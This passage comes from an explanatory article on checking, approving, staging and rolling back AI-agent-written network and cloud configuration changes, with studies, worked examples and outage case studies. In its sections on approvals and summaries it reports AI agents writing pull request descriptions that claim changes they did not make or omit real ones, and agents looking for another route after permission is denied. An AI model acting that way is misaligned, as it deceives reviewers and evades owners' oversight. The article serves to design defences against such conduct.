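To test the database rule, an engineer applies it in the twin and tries to connect from 10.90.0.15. The connection succeeds, so the change fails the test. The test catches the error only if the twin includes the guest network, which a team might leave out to save effort, and if somebody thinks to try connecting from it. A twin is also poorly suited to testing whether five web servers can handle the evening's traffic, which only checks on the live system can settle.

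Researchers have automated such trials. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) describes a system that writes network configurations with a language model. GraphCue builds a small test network in containers, applies the proposed configuration and checks the interfaces, the links between routing neighbours and the connections between selected endpoints. It turns each failure into an instruction for the model's next attempt, and it clears away the failed configuration and rebuilds the network so that leftovers can't affect that attempt.

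The best-described industrial example comes from Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecom company, and Outshift, Cisco's unit for new products. *Driving autonomous network operations* (Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-month trial based on a real outage. Swisscom had tested a routine change to its routing in a physical lab, but the tests missed the change's effect on a dependent service. The change lacked a metric, a number routers use to compare routes, and traffic went round in a loop.

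For the trial, Outshift built a digital twin of Swisscom's network and replayed the change on it. An engineer describes the change in a ticket, and an AI agent looks up everything connected to the two routers involved to predict what the change could affect. A second agent writes tests for the risks this reveals and specifies the expected results. A third copies the latest version of the network, adds the proposed configuration and runs the tests, some of them with a formal verification tool. The replayed change failed at first, then passed after a correction based on the test report, and the system attached the record to the ticket.

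The trial shows that a twin can reproduce a fault that a physical lab missed. Carofiglio and colleagues, who work for the two companies, also present it as proof that the system can reduce outages caused by changes, but the evidence for that is weaker. The team replayed a single incident and knew which failure it was looking for, and the paper gives no figures for missed errors or false alarms. A better test would give the system several hundred past changes, most of them harmless, without telling its developers which ones had caused trouble.

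### Feeding the results back to the AI

A company can return the results of a check to the AI system and let it repair its own proposal. *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this, in which GPT-4 had to translate a Cisco router's configuration into the format of Juniper, another manufacturer. Batfish looked for syntax errors, a second tool called Campion compared the behaviour of the two configurations, and a script turned each finding into a prompt for GPT-4.

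Automatic prompts fixed only six of the eight errors the researchers list in the translation. It took about 20 automatic prompts and 2 from a person to reach a version in which neither tool found an error. A second task, on a network of seven routers, took 12 automatic prompts and 2 from a person. GPT-4 sometimes introduced a new error while fixing another, or brought back one it had already fixed, so every check has to run again after each repair.

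A counterexample didn't always help. In the second task, GPT-4 had to block any route that carried one of four labels, but its filter blocked only routes that carried all four. Batfish produced a route that carried one label and still got through. GPT-4 couldn't correct the filter until a person told it to put each condition in a separate block.

A later system uses a similar loop for data-centre networks. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) reports that only 33% of the model's configurations had valid syntax at first. The verifier corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds, which would bring the valid share to about 92%. Of the configurations that passed the verifier, 77% could be deployed without errors. These percentages are rough because they seem to come from samples of about a dozen (76.92% is 10 out of 13).

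In the same experiment, the system got no answers right when it had the verifier but couldn't look up the network's current configuration. With the lookup, accuracy reached 46%, and it rose to 77% when the model first described in plain language what it had found. The verifier's error messages can show that an answer is wrong, but they don't contain the facts about the network that the model needs to produce a correct one.

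By 2025, GPT-4 could write simple rules correctly without a loop if it wrote them one at a time. Mondal and colleagues ran a small test with 14 routing policies, and all its rules passed at the first attempt. It was still hard to decide where to put each rule among the existing ones, because the request didn't specify this. Their system uses Batfish to find a route that two positions would treat differently and asks the user which outcome is right. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions. A new rule that overlaps 100 existing ones has 101 possible positions, so seven questions would be enough, since 2⁷ = 128. However, the prototype could choose only between the top and the bottom of the list.

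Repairing a large network is much harder. In the 2026 benchmark by Protogeros and colleagues, nine models had to fix 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 devices, and Batfish checked the results. Each model had one attempt, with a retry only if the program couldn't read its answer. GPT-5.2 did best, fully repairing the network without new damage in 25.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 24.3% and caused less damage overall. On average, new violations made up 3.5% of all violations, old and new, in its cases, compared with 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Newer models would probably score higher.

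The researchers conclude that such repairs need a verifier in the loop, but they didn't test one. The experiments that report figures from before and after such a loop are small or use older models. In Jouini's larger experiment, feedback removed most of the errors that produced an error message, but not the cases where the configuration failed to do what was intended.

### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

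Companies often ask an AI system to write tests along with a change. Suppose the agent chose 10.0.0.0/8 because an old document gives that as the reporting service's range. It would probably also write one test that an address in 10.0.0.0/8 can connect and another that an outside address, such as 203.0.113.7, cannot. Both would pass, even on a perfect digital twin, because the rule and the tests are based on the same wrong range.

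Such tests still catch slips, such as a mistyped address. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are wrong, 6% because of slips and 4% because of misunderstandings. If its own tests catch nine in ten slips and no misunderstandings, the share of wrong changes falls to 0.6% + 4% = 4.6%. The tests remove more than half of the errors, but 87% of the rest are misunderstandings. A reviewer may check these changes less carefully because they passed the tests.

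Measured gains from self-checking are modest. In *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration* (2026), having a language model check its own configurations raised its average success rate by 8.2% when it wrote each configuration in one piece.

A formal proof doesn't rule out a misread request if the same model writes both the rule and the specification it is checked against. In the 2025 system by Mondal and colleagues, GPT-4 writes a rule and a formal specification of what the rule should do, and Batfish checks that the two match. A match shows only that GPT-4 interpreted the request the same way twice, so the user also has to read the specification and confirm it. That is realistic because the specification describes a single rule in a few lines. Few people would check a specification of a whole network as carefully.

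The source of a test's expected result matters most. In *Self-evolving network verifiers*, one AI agent extended a verification tool to cover new routing features, and a second agent read its code and wrote further tests. In some runs, both agents used the same model. The tests still exposed errors, because a reference system calculated the expected results independently of both agents. For one feature, the coding agents had followed a published standard for choosing between routes, and the new tests showed that the reference system compared two of the criteria in the opposite order.

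The starting tests alone would have missed some errors. For another feature, the tool at first failed 100 of 316 tests. After the coding agent fixed those failures, the second agent kept adding tests, and some of those failed too. Protogeros and colleagues warn that errors may remain even when the second agent has no more tests to propose. For two of the three features, the reference system was Batfish, which is itself a model, so the new tool would have copied any mistake in Batfish.

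The expected result of a configuration change can come from the owner, a past outage or the network's behaviour before the change. A second AI model that reads the same request is a weaker source because it lacks the same facts as the first. The Swisscom workflow falls between the two, because its agents write the expected results themselves but also use a network map that includes dependencies missing from the ticket.

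The agent that proposes a change also shouldn't be able to edit the policies and invariants, skip a check or summarise the result for the reviewer. Bilal and colleagues call for gates that an agent cannot bypass, and they caution that a network verifier's good record doesn't show that an AI agent has used it successfully. The database's owner is best placed to write the invariant about guests, because the request for the reporting service didn't mention guests.

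## Getting an approval from the owner that means something

The reporting team asked for access to the database, so it has no reason to object to a rule that grants it. If the rule also lets guests connect, the database team has to deal with the consequences, and nobody has asked that team. The requester's consent shows only that the change does what the requester wanted. The database team, as the owner, also has to approve the change, with enough information to recognize a reason to refuse.

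### Finding the owners

Many companies record who owns which files. On GitHub, a service for storing code, a file named CODEOWNERS assigns folders and files to people or teams. When someone proposes an edit, GitHub requests a review from the owners of the edited files, and a company can block the edit until an owner approves it.

This would send the database rule to the wrong team. The agent edited a firewall file, which belongs to the network team, and did not change the database's own files. The network team can judge whether the rule is in the right place, but it may not know who is supposed to read the database.

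A company can find the right owners by checking which systems the change affects. The plan lists the resources the tool will change, and a before-and-after comparison of reachability lists the systems that gain or lose connections. For each system on either list, a program looks up the owner in an inventory or in an "owner" label on the cloud resource. Labels go out of date when people change jobs. If the lookup finds nobody, the change should wait until a team accepts responsibility for the system. Accepting the requester's approval instead would mean that nobody responsible for the system had approved the change.

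Some of the affected parties may be other companies. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, studied more than a million changes that firms made in 2019. According to its *Implementing technology change*, most of these firms did not track their suppliers' changes, and suppliers often didn't announce them, which left the firms in the same position as the database team. Suppliers' changes caused 22% of third-party incidents.

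The network team needs to approve the database rule's place in the firewall, and the database team needs to approve who gains access. If both teams are listed on the same line of CODEOWNERS, GitHub accepts an approval from either one, so the company has to require the two approvals separately. Waiting for several teams takes time. If five owners each have an independent 90% chance of answering within a day, the chance that all five do is only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Splitting a change into parts with one owner each shortens the wait, if each part is safe to apply by itself.

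Regulations often require separation of duties, which means that the author of a change can't also approve it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google's research programme on software delivery, recommends meeting this requirement through review by a colleague. If an engineer asks an AI agent for a change and then approves what it writes, the engineer should count as the author, because one person has controlled the whole process. A second AI model can check the change, but nobody can hold it to account for a wrong approval. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners about AI-written code, respondents said they valued clear statements of who owned a change. They also said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations. The survey did not record how they actually reviewed code.

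### What the owner needs to see

Suppose the company has no invariant about guests, so the database rule has passed every check. A useful request to the database team might look like this:

| Item | Database rule |
|---|---|
| Exact difference | One new firewall rule: 10.0.0.0/8 may connect to 10.30.0.5 on port 5432 |
| Affected systems | The database, which all guest addresses can now contact |
| Check results | Syntax and plan passed; no invariant covers guests |
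| Assumed facts | The reporting service uses 10.0.0.0/8, according to a wiki page from 2023 |
| Rollback plan | Delete the rule and close any connections it allowed |

The owner would probably stop at the second row. A program should fill in the first three rows from the plan and the checks, because the agent's own account could repeat its mistake. The agent has to supply the assumptions, and it may leave out the one that matters.

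*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how much this kind of information helps. Eighty volunteers approved or refused an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows the agent built it from raw invoices.

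| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half between the first screen and the last, while decisions took about 17 seconds longer and reviewers refused a few more good actions. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from spelling out the consequence is less certain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each of the last two screens.

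These rates don't carry over directly to infrastructure. The agent's errors came from instructions hidden in documents, not from honest mistakes, and the volunteers weren't owners. Half of the actions were bad, a far higher share than an owner normally sees, which may have made the reviewers more alert. But the reviewer's problem is the same, because the database rule also looks harmless until someone connects it with a fact from elsewhere.

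Some evidence supports listing the assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people were given different kinds of prompts to make them think as they reviewed AI-written plans for writing tasks. Those asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those asked "what if" questions missed the most. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and found no meaningful gain in accuracy, although participants found errors faster and felt more confident. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) says it is still an open question what evidence improves reviews of AI-written changes.

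### Why a good summary can mislead

The agent might describe its change as "Allows the reporting service to reach the database." The sentence is accurate and easy to read, and an owner who relied on it would approve the rule.

Some summaries are false. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description for the reviewer, and found that 1.7% of the descriptions clearly disagreed with the code, ranging from 0.4% to 8.7% between agents. Of 432 mismatches classified by hand, 45.4% claimed a change the agent hadn't made and 22.0% left out significant changes. Omissions are more dangerous in infrastructure, because a reviewer who looks for a claimed change will notice that it's missing but has no reason to look for one the description doesn't mention.

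The 1.7% figure is probably too low. The automatic measure missed 45% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, and it compared only rough features such as the length of the description and the file types it mentioned. It would accept the agent's sentence about the reporting service, which matches the rule.

Showing the raw command instead of a summary doesn't solve the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows any code in that script to run.

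*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found explanations can make people rely on AI more, but reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A summary is therefore safer if each claim links to the plan line or test result that supports it.

### One approval for one plan

An owner's approval can become outdated if the plan or the network changes after the owner reviews it. Suppose the database team approves the correct rule on Monday, which admits 10.20.4.0/24. If the agent widens the range on Tuesday while fixing something else, or a colleague gives those addresses to the guest network, the approval now covers a risk that the database team never saw.

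A company can guard against a plan being changed after approval by storing a hash of the plan with the approval. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit produces a different code. Just before applying the plan, the tool calculates the hash again and stops if it doesn't match. GitHub has a related setting that cancels approvals when someone adds further edits, but the company has to turn it on.

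Changes in the live system are harder to detect. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if its state file has changed since it made the plan, but a manual edit in the web portal doesn't alter the state file, so Terraform would still apply the plan. A safer process rereads the live resources just before the change and reruns the plan and the checks. The approval stands only if the results match what the owner saw. Having approvals expire, for example after 24 hours, gives some protection against changes that the checks don't cover.

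Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes AI-written changes that were valid at first but conflicted with the code by the time anyone tried to merge them. The conflict stops the merge, whereas an outdated firewall rule can go live without an error message.

The approval should lapse only when something the checks depend on has changed, such as the firewall, the routes to the database or the guest network's addresses. If any change anywhere cancelled every approval, a busy company would struggle to make any changes.

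*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another path after someone denies them permission. If the database team rejects the /8 rule, the agent might route the reporting service through a web server that already has access. The refusal should therefore stay on the ticket, and any new route to the database should go back to the same team for approval.

### How often reviewers catch errors

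Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and to discount evidence against it. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. The database rule makes the second error more likely, since the agent raised no concern about guests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment on approving agents' commands. Partway through a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt in which a clearly dangerous command had replaced the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has a stake in these results, because it published the study to explain why it was making that check the default.

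Owners would probably do better than these testers, who worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so were more likely to reach 50. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and the database rule is much harder to spot. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

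People do better when they know what they asked for, but they still approve many actions that go beyond it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group of 35 set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They stopped only 40% of the 245 excessive actions they faced, and they had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. The group that decided on every action separately stopped about 60%.

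A reviewer can do a lot of checking and still review a change badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but missed hidden defects because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed them. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, the connection test in the database example couldn't have exposed the error.

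Reviewers can also adopt a wrong suggestion in place of their own judgement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to hard questions. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. AI-written reviews don't reliably help either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received them found additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

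People can also trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Unlike in most approvals, they gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and *Trusting the Tool* lists this order among the methods that reduce over-reliance. An approval form could use the same order by asking the database team which addresses should be able to connect before it shows the proposed rule. The team would enter 10.20.4.0/24, and a program would report that the rule admits far more addresses.

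### Volume and time pressure

As AI systems produce more changes, people review them less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks pull requests in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. The drop in both groups suggests that reviewers are short of time. Code quality is unlikely to have improved enough to explain it.

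The effect of time pressure by itself is less clear. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older work from aviation, medicine and the military, in which people skipped independent checks more often when they had a lot to attend to. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds the research on time limits inconsistent and suggests that their effect depends on the task. On effort, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when a correction took extra work. An approval form that needs one click to accept but a written justification to refuse is therefore likely to discourage owners from rejecting wrong changes.

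### The case against approving everything

If people miss so many errors, requiring approval for every change may do more harm than good. Each request takes time and makes the next one less likely to get proper attention. Some people switch the prompts off, as the users had done in 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files. Others keep clicking through them. *Why Network Leaders Aren't Ready to Hand the Keys to AI Agents* (Lefner), a vendor's article, cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that approval under time pressure can create "a false sense of safety".

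The best-known evidence against heavy approval processes predates AI agents. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists outside the team that proposes them. In its 2019 research, DORA found that this kind of external approval slowed delivery, and it found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also encourages teams to release their work in large batches, which are riskier. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes an earlier analysis of surveys from 2014 to 2017, which also found no correlation between external approval and the failure rate.

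The FCA's figures also raise doubts about these boards. They approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and some rejected none. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

This evidence doesn't prove that approval does nothing. Major changes are harder, and might have failed even more often without a board. Octopus Deploy says companies sometimes set up boards after a series of failures, so boards could reduce failures and still not be correlated with a lower failure rate. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents. DORA objects to boards because people far from a change may not understand its implications, but a database's owner is the person most likely to understand them.

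A better answer to the objection is to ask for fewer approvals and spend more time on each. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewing every change for 3 minutes takes 50 hours, and if reviewers catch 20% of the errors at that speed, they stop 4. Now suppose a program picks out the 100 riskiest changes, which include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Reviewing each of these for 30 minutes also takes 50 hours, and if reviewers catch 60% of the 15 errors, they stop 9.

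The result depends on how well the program sorts the changes. If the risky group contained only 5 of the wrong ones, the longer reviews would stop 3, and quick reviews would have been better. Blast radius and the results of earlier checks look like a better basis for sorting than the agent's stated confidence, because that confidence separates right changes from wrong ones poorly.

Anthropic's usage data offer some support for asking owners to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for single commands but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some may reject a plan because they've changed their minds rather than because they found an error, but the rejections still suggest that people read plans and think about them. Asking the database team to approve one complete plan is probably better than asking it to approve 40 commands. Cisco's Joe Vaccaro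 describes a similar approach in TFiR's *How to Make Agentic Network Operations Trustworthy and Auditable*, with customers choosing how much to involve people in each type of event.

A company can measure whether its approvals work by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. It occasionally sends owners requests with known errors, on a system that will never apply the changes, and records how many they refuse. It should also record how often they refuse good changes, since an owner who rejects everything would catch every error. Owners should know that these tests happen, but not when.

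### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for some infrastructure systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. High-risk systems include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, such as major cloud services and data centres. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duty for this group to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property, and exclude those used solely for cybersecurity. The duty would therefore cover an AI that controls fire alarms in a data centre, but probably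 not one that edits firewall rules.

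## Applying a change in stages and undoing it

A change that has passed every check and has its owner's approval can still be wrong, because the model of the network was incomplete or nobody thought of the right invariant. Applying it in stages limits how many users the mistake reaches, and rollback limits how long it lasts. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Save the earlier state, including live settings that no file records.
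2. Apply the change to a canary, a small part of the system that receives it first.
3. Compare the canary's health measures, such as errors and response times, with those of similar machines that haven't changed.
4. If they match, widen the change in steps, for example to 10%, 50% and then 100% of the machines, and compare again after each step.
5. Check the live state by a route that doesn't depend on the agent's report.

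If a comparison fails, a program should restore the saved state straight away. Engineers can look for the cause afterwards.

The first step is easy to get wrong. In the earlier website example, the Terraform file listed four servers although twelve were running, and the agent changed the 4 to a 5. If an engineer reverts the file, Terraform will reduce the site to four servers, which is worse than the agent's mistake. Only a record of the live system would show that twelve had been running.

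### How many requests a canary needs

Suppose an agent changes a setting on a website's servers, and the team sends 1% of the traffic to servers with the new setting. Normally 0.1% of requests fail, but the new setting raises this to 1%. Among the first 1,000 canary requests, the expected number of errors, λ, is 1 if the change is harmless and 10 if it has this fault. When errors are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the approximate probability of exactly *k* errors:

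P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

An alarm that goes off at five errors misses the fault if the canary produces four or fewer. With λ = 10, the probability of that is

e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 50 + 166.7 + 416.7) ≈ 0.03

so the alarm detects the fault about 97% of the time. With λ = 1, the probability of four errors or fewer is

e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.167 + 0.042) ≈ 0.996

so a harmless change sets off the alarm about 0.4% of the time. The same calculation shows what happens with other choices, again with a normal error rate of 0.1%:

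| Canary requests | Error rate with the fault | Alarm at | Fault detected | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 5 errors | 97% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3 errors | 99.7% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 error | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 5 errors | 5% | 0.4% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 30 errors | 96% | 2% |

A canary of 1,000 requests is good at catching a tenfold rise in errors but nearly useless for catching a doubling. If the site handles 100 requests a second, a 1% canary collects 1,000 requests in about 17 minutes and 20,000 in about five and a half hours. In those 17 minutes, a fault that raised errors tenfold would cause about 10 failed requests on the canary, compared with about 1,000 if the change had been applied to the whole site.

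Real errors are often not independent. One customer's faulty program might retry the same bad request five times in a second and set off the alarm by itself, so it can be better to count affected users than failed requests. Error rates also change with the time of day, so operators should compare the changed machines with unchanged ones over the same minutes, not with yesterday's average.

Teams usually watch more than one measure. If a harmless change has a 0.4% chance of setting off each of 20 independent alarms, the chance that at least one goes off is about 7.7%. A team that makes 1,000 harmless changes a month would then see false alarms on about 77 of them. Most would only delay the change, but people who see that many false alarms will be tempted to override the next alarm.

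Some faults, such as the website's shortage of servers in the evening, take hours to appear, so a change that affects capacity should stay at a small step through at least one busy period. That wait conflicts with the speed at which AI systems produce changes. In *AI in SRE*, an undated paper on how Google runs its services, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect fixed waiting times and standard canaries to become bottlenecks. They want automated tests that adapt the pace of each rollout. Such tests could shorten the wait for faults that show up as errors, but a test run in the morning cannot show how real evening traffic will behave.

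### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A canary tests only the code and settings that its traffic uses, which can leave a lot untested, as Google's outage of June 2025 showed. AI played no reported part in that outage.

Google had released new code one region at a time for Service Control, the part of its cloud that checks requests against usage quotas. The code contained a flaw that only a new kind of policy entry would trigger. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, no such entry existed during the rollout, so the faulty code never ran and every region looked healthy.

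At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. The database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

No canary requests passed through the faulty code, so the expected number of errors in the calculation above was zero, however bad the flaw was. Google had released the code in stages, but not the policy data that triggered the flaw. An AI agent that edits quotas, firewall lists or feature settings is changing this kind of data, and a company that stages only software releases would apply those edits everywhere at once.

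In its report, Google blames missing error handling and a missing feature flag, a switch that turns on new code gradually. According to the copy on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, Google judged that a flag would have exposed the problem in staging. That is plausible if someone had also tried a policy of the new kind there, because without one the code would not have run even with the flag on.

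The code did have a "red button" to switch off that part of the policy checks. Cyber Security News reports that Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed the button within 40. But the policy had spread within seconds, so the outage was long despite the quick diagnosis and prepared off switch. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which relays Google's first analysis, says most regions recovered within two hours, but an overloaded policy database delayed recovery in the us-central1 region. A rollback that restarts everything at once can cause a second failure, so it may need stages too.

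### Checking the live state

A canary of any size would miss the wrong database rule, because the reporting service works, the database responds at its usual speed, and a guest who connects to it produces no error. If anything, the health measures show more successful connections than before.

Two checks on the live system could catch the mistake. A small program on the guest network can try to connect to the database every minute and raise an alarm if it succeeds. A second program, with its own read-only account, can compare the firewall's rules with the plan the owner approved. The connection attempt is the better test here because the owner may have approved 10.0.0.0/8, and the second check finds the mistake only if the approved plan was right.

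Neither program should get its information from the agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a system at Google that separates them in this way. The agent that diagnoses an incident can't carry out a repair itself. It sends a request to a separate control layer, which does a dry run, executes the action and polls the infrastructure to see whether the repair worked. Engineers can also pause all the agents' actions at once. The paper gives no figures for how often this layer has stopped or corrected a wrong action.

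A live check can also fail if a tool gives a faulty reply with no error message, like the empty search result that led to the deleted load balancer. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this problem. It looks for configuration drift, which means differences between the live infrastructure and the files that describe it.

RIVA has two agents. The verifier picks a property to test, such as whether a machine is reachable, and interprets the evidence. The other agent writes and runs the commands. The verifier may reach a conclusion only after *K* different commands, such as a ping and a test message, have tested the same property. The idea is that two different commands are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

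Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on the detection, localisation and diagnosis tasks in AIOpsLab, running each task five times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They compared it with a single ReAct agent, a common type that alternates between reasoning and running tools. To simulate a fault, they made either the log tool or the metrics tool return an empty reply. The table shows the average success rates.

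| System | All tools working | Log tool faulty | Metrics tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that RIVA raises accuracy with faulty tools from 27.3% to 50.0%, the averages of the last two columns. But a faulty tool barely lowered the single agent's accuracy, so there was little loss for RIVA to recover. RIVA was even more accurate with a faulty tool than with all tools working. Logs may distract the model, since the single agent also got better at detecting incidents when the log tool returned nothing. Faulty tools clearly hurt performance on the harder task of locating a fault, where the single agent's success rate fell from 22.2% to 11.1% and RIVA's from 40% to 20%.

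Cross-checking seems to help. The researchers credit most of the gain when tools worked to the division of labour between two agents, but the same two agents did no better than one when only one command was required (*K* = 1), so the second command made the difference. Requiring a third made performance much worse because AIOpsLab doesn't offer three ways to test the same property, and the agent searched for a third until it ran out of steps. A company that requires several confirmations therefore needs a rule for when they aren't available, such as reporting a less certain result to a person. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest something similar.

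These tasks involve diagnosing faults, so the results don't directly measure how well RIVA finds drift. An empty reply is also easier to doubt than an old one that looks current. Two commands that query the same outdated record would satisfy RIVA's rule and return the same wrong answer. Reading the firewall's settings and attempting a connection would be a better pair of checks for the database rule, because they share few points of failure.

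### Ways to roll back

The simplest way to undo a change is versioned configuration, in which the company keeps every earlier version of its files and an engineer restores and applies an old one. With infrastructure as code, restoring an old version is a new change with its own plan, which somebody should read because it may include deletions. Some network equipment keeps versions itself. IP Infusion's *Commit Rollback*, a manual for one such system, describes numbered changes and a command that undoes every change after a chosen number.

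Rolling back is harder when changes come quickly. At 1,000 changes a month, about eight more are made in the six hours it might take to notice a fault. Returning to the last version known to be good would undo those too, and one of them might have closed a security hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend switching off only the faulty part, or having an AI system write a targeted correction. Switching off the faulty part is sound if the switch already exists. A correction is another AI-written change, made in a hurry during an outage, so it needs the same checks as the original. Small changes that an engineer can revert one at a time avoid much of the problem.

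Configuration files don't contain a company's data, so databases and disks need snapshots, which are copies from a particular moment. Restoring a snapshot loses everything written since it was taken. With a snapshot every 24 hours and a failure at a random time, the average loss is 12 hours of work. Taking an extra snapshot just before a risky change reduces the loss to the work done between the change and its discovery. Snapshots have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, unlike the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS backups. A team can rely on a snapshot only after it has restored one successfully.

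Timed commits are the best protection against a change that cuts off the person or agent making it. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains how they work on the company's routers. The change takes effect at once, but the router goes back to the previous configuration unless it receives a confirmation within a deadline, 10 minutes by default. IP Infusion's equipment has the same feature with a default of 5 minutes.

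The router does this by itself, even if nobody can reach it any more. Mike (2022) wrote on a mailing list for network operators that typing errors had meant sending someone to a site hours away to regain control, and that timed commits had ended this. Juniper's timed commits don't cover the ephemeral database, a special configuration store, so a team should make sure that its agent doesn't write there.

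Confirmation of a timed commit should come from a separate check rather than from the agent. If the agent confirms the database rule after testing the reporting service's connection, the wrong rule becomes permanent. Juniper Networks documents a way to use a separate check in Junos Space, a platform for managing Juniper equipment. The platform makes a timed commit, and a separate routine verifies the change on the device. If the result is good, the platform confirms the change. Otherwise, the device rolls back. For the database rule, the routine would need to include the connection attempt from the guest network.

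### Facebook, 4 October 2021

A rollback plan is useless if nobody can carry it out. Facebook (2021) described such a case, which also didn't involve AI, the day after it happened.

During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity on Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centres, disconnected the entire backbone. An automatic audit should have stopped the command, but the audit tool had a bug. Facebook's name servers then lost contact with the data centres. They are designed to treat this as a sign of a bad connection, so they stopped announcing their own addresses to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one location has a fault, but every location did it at once, so nobody outside could look up Facebook's addresses.

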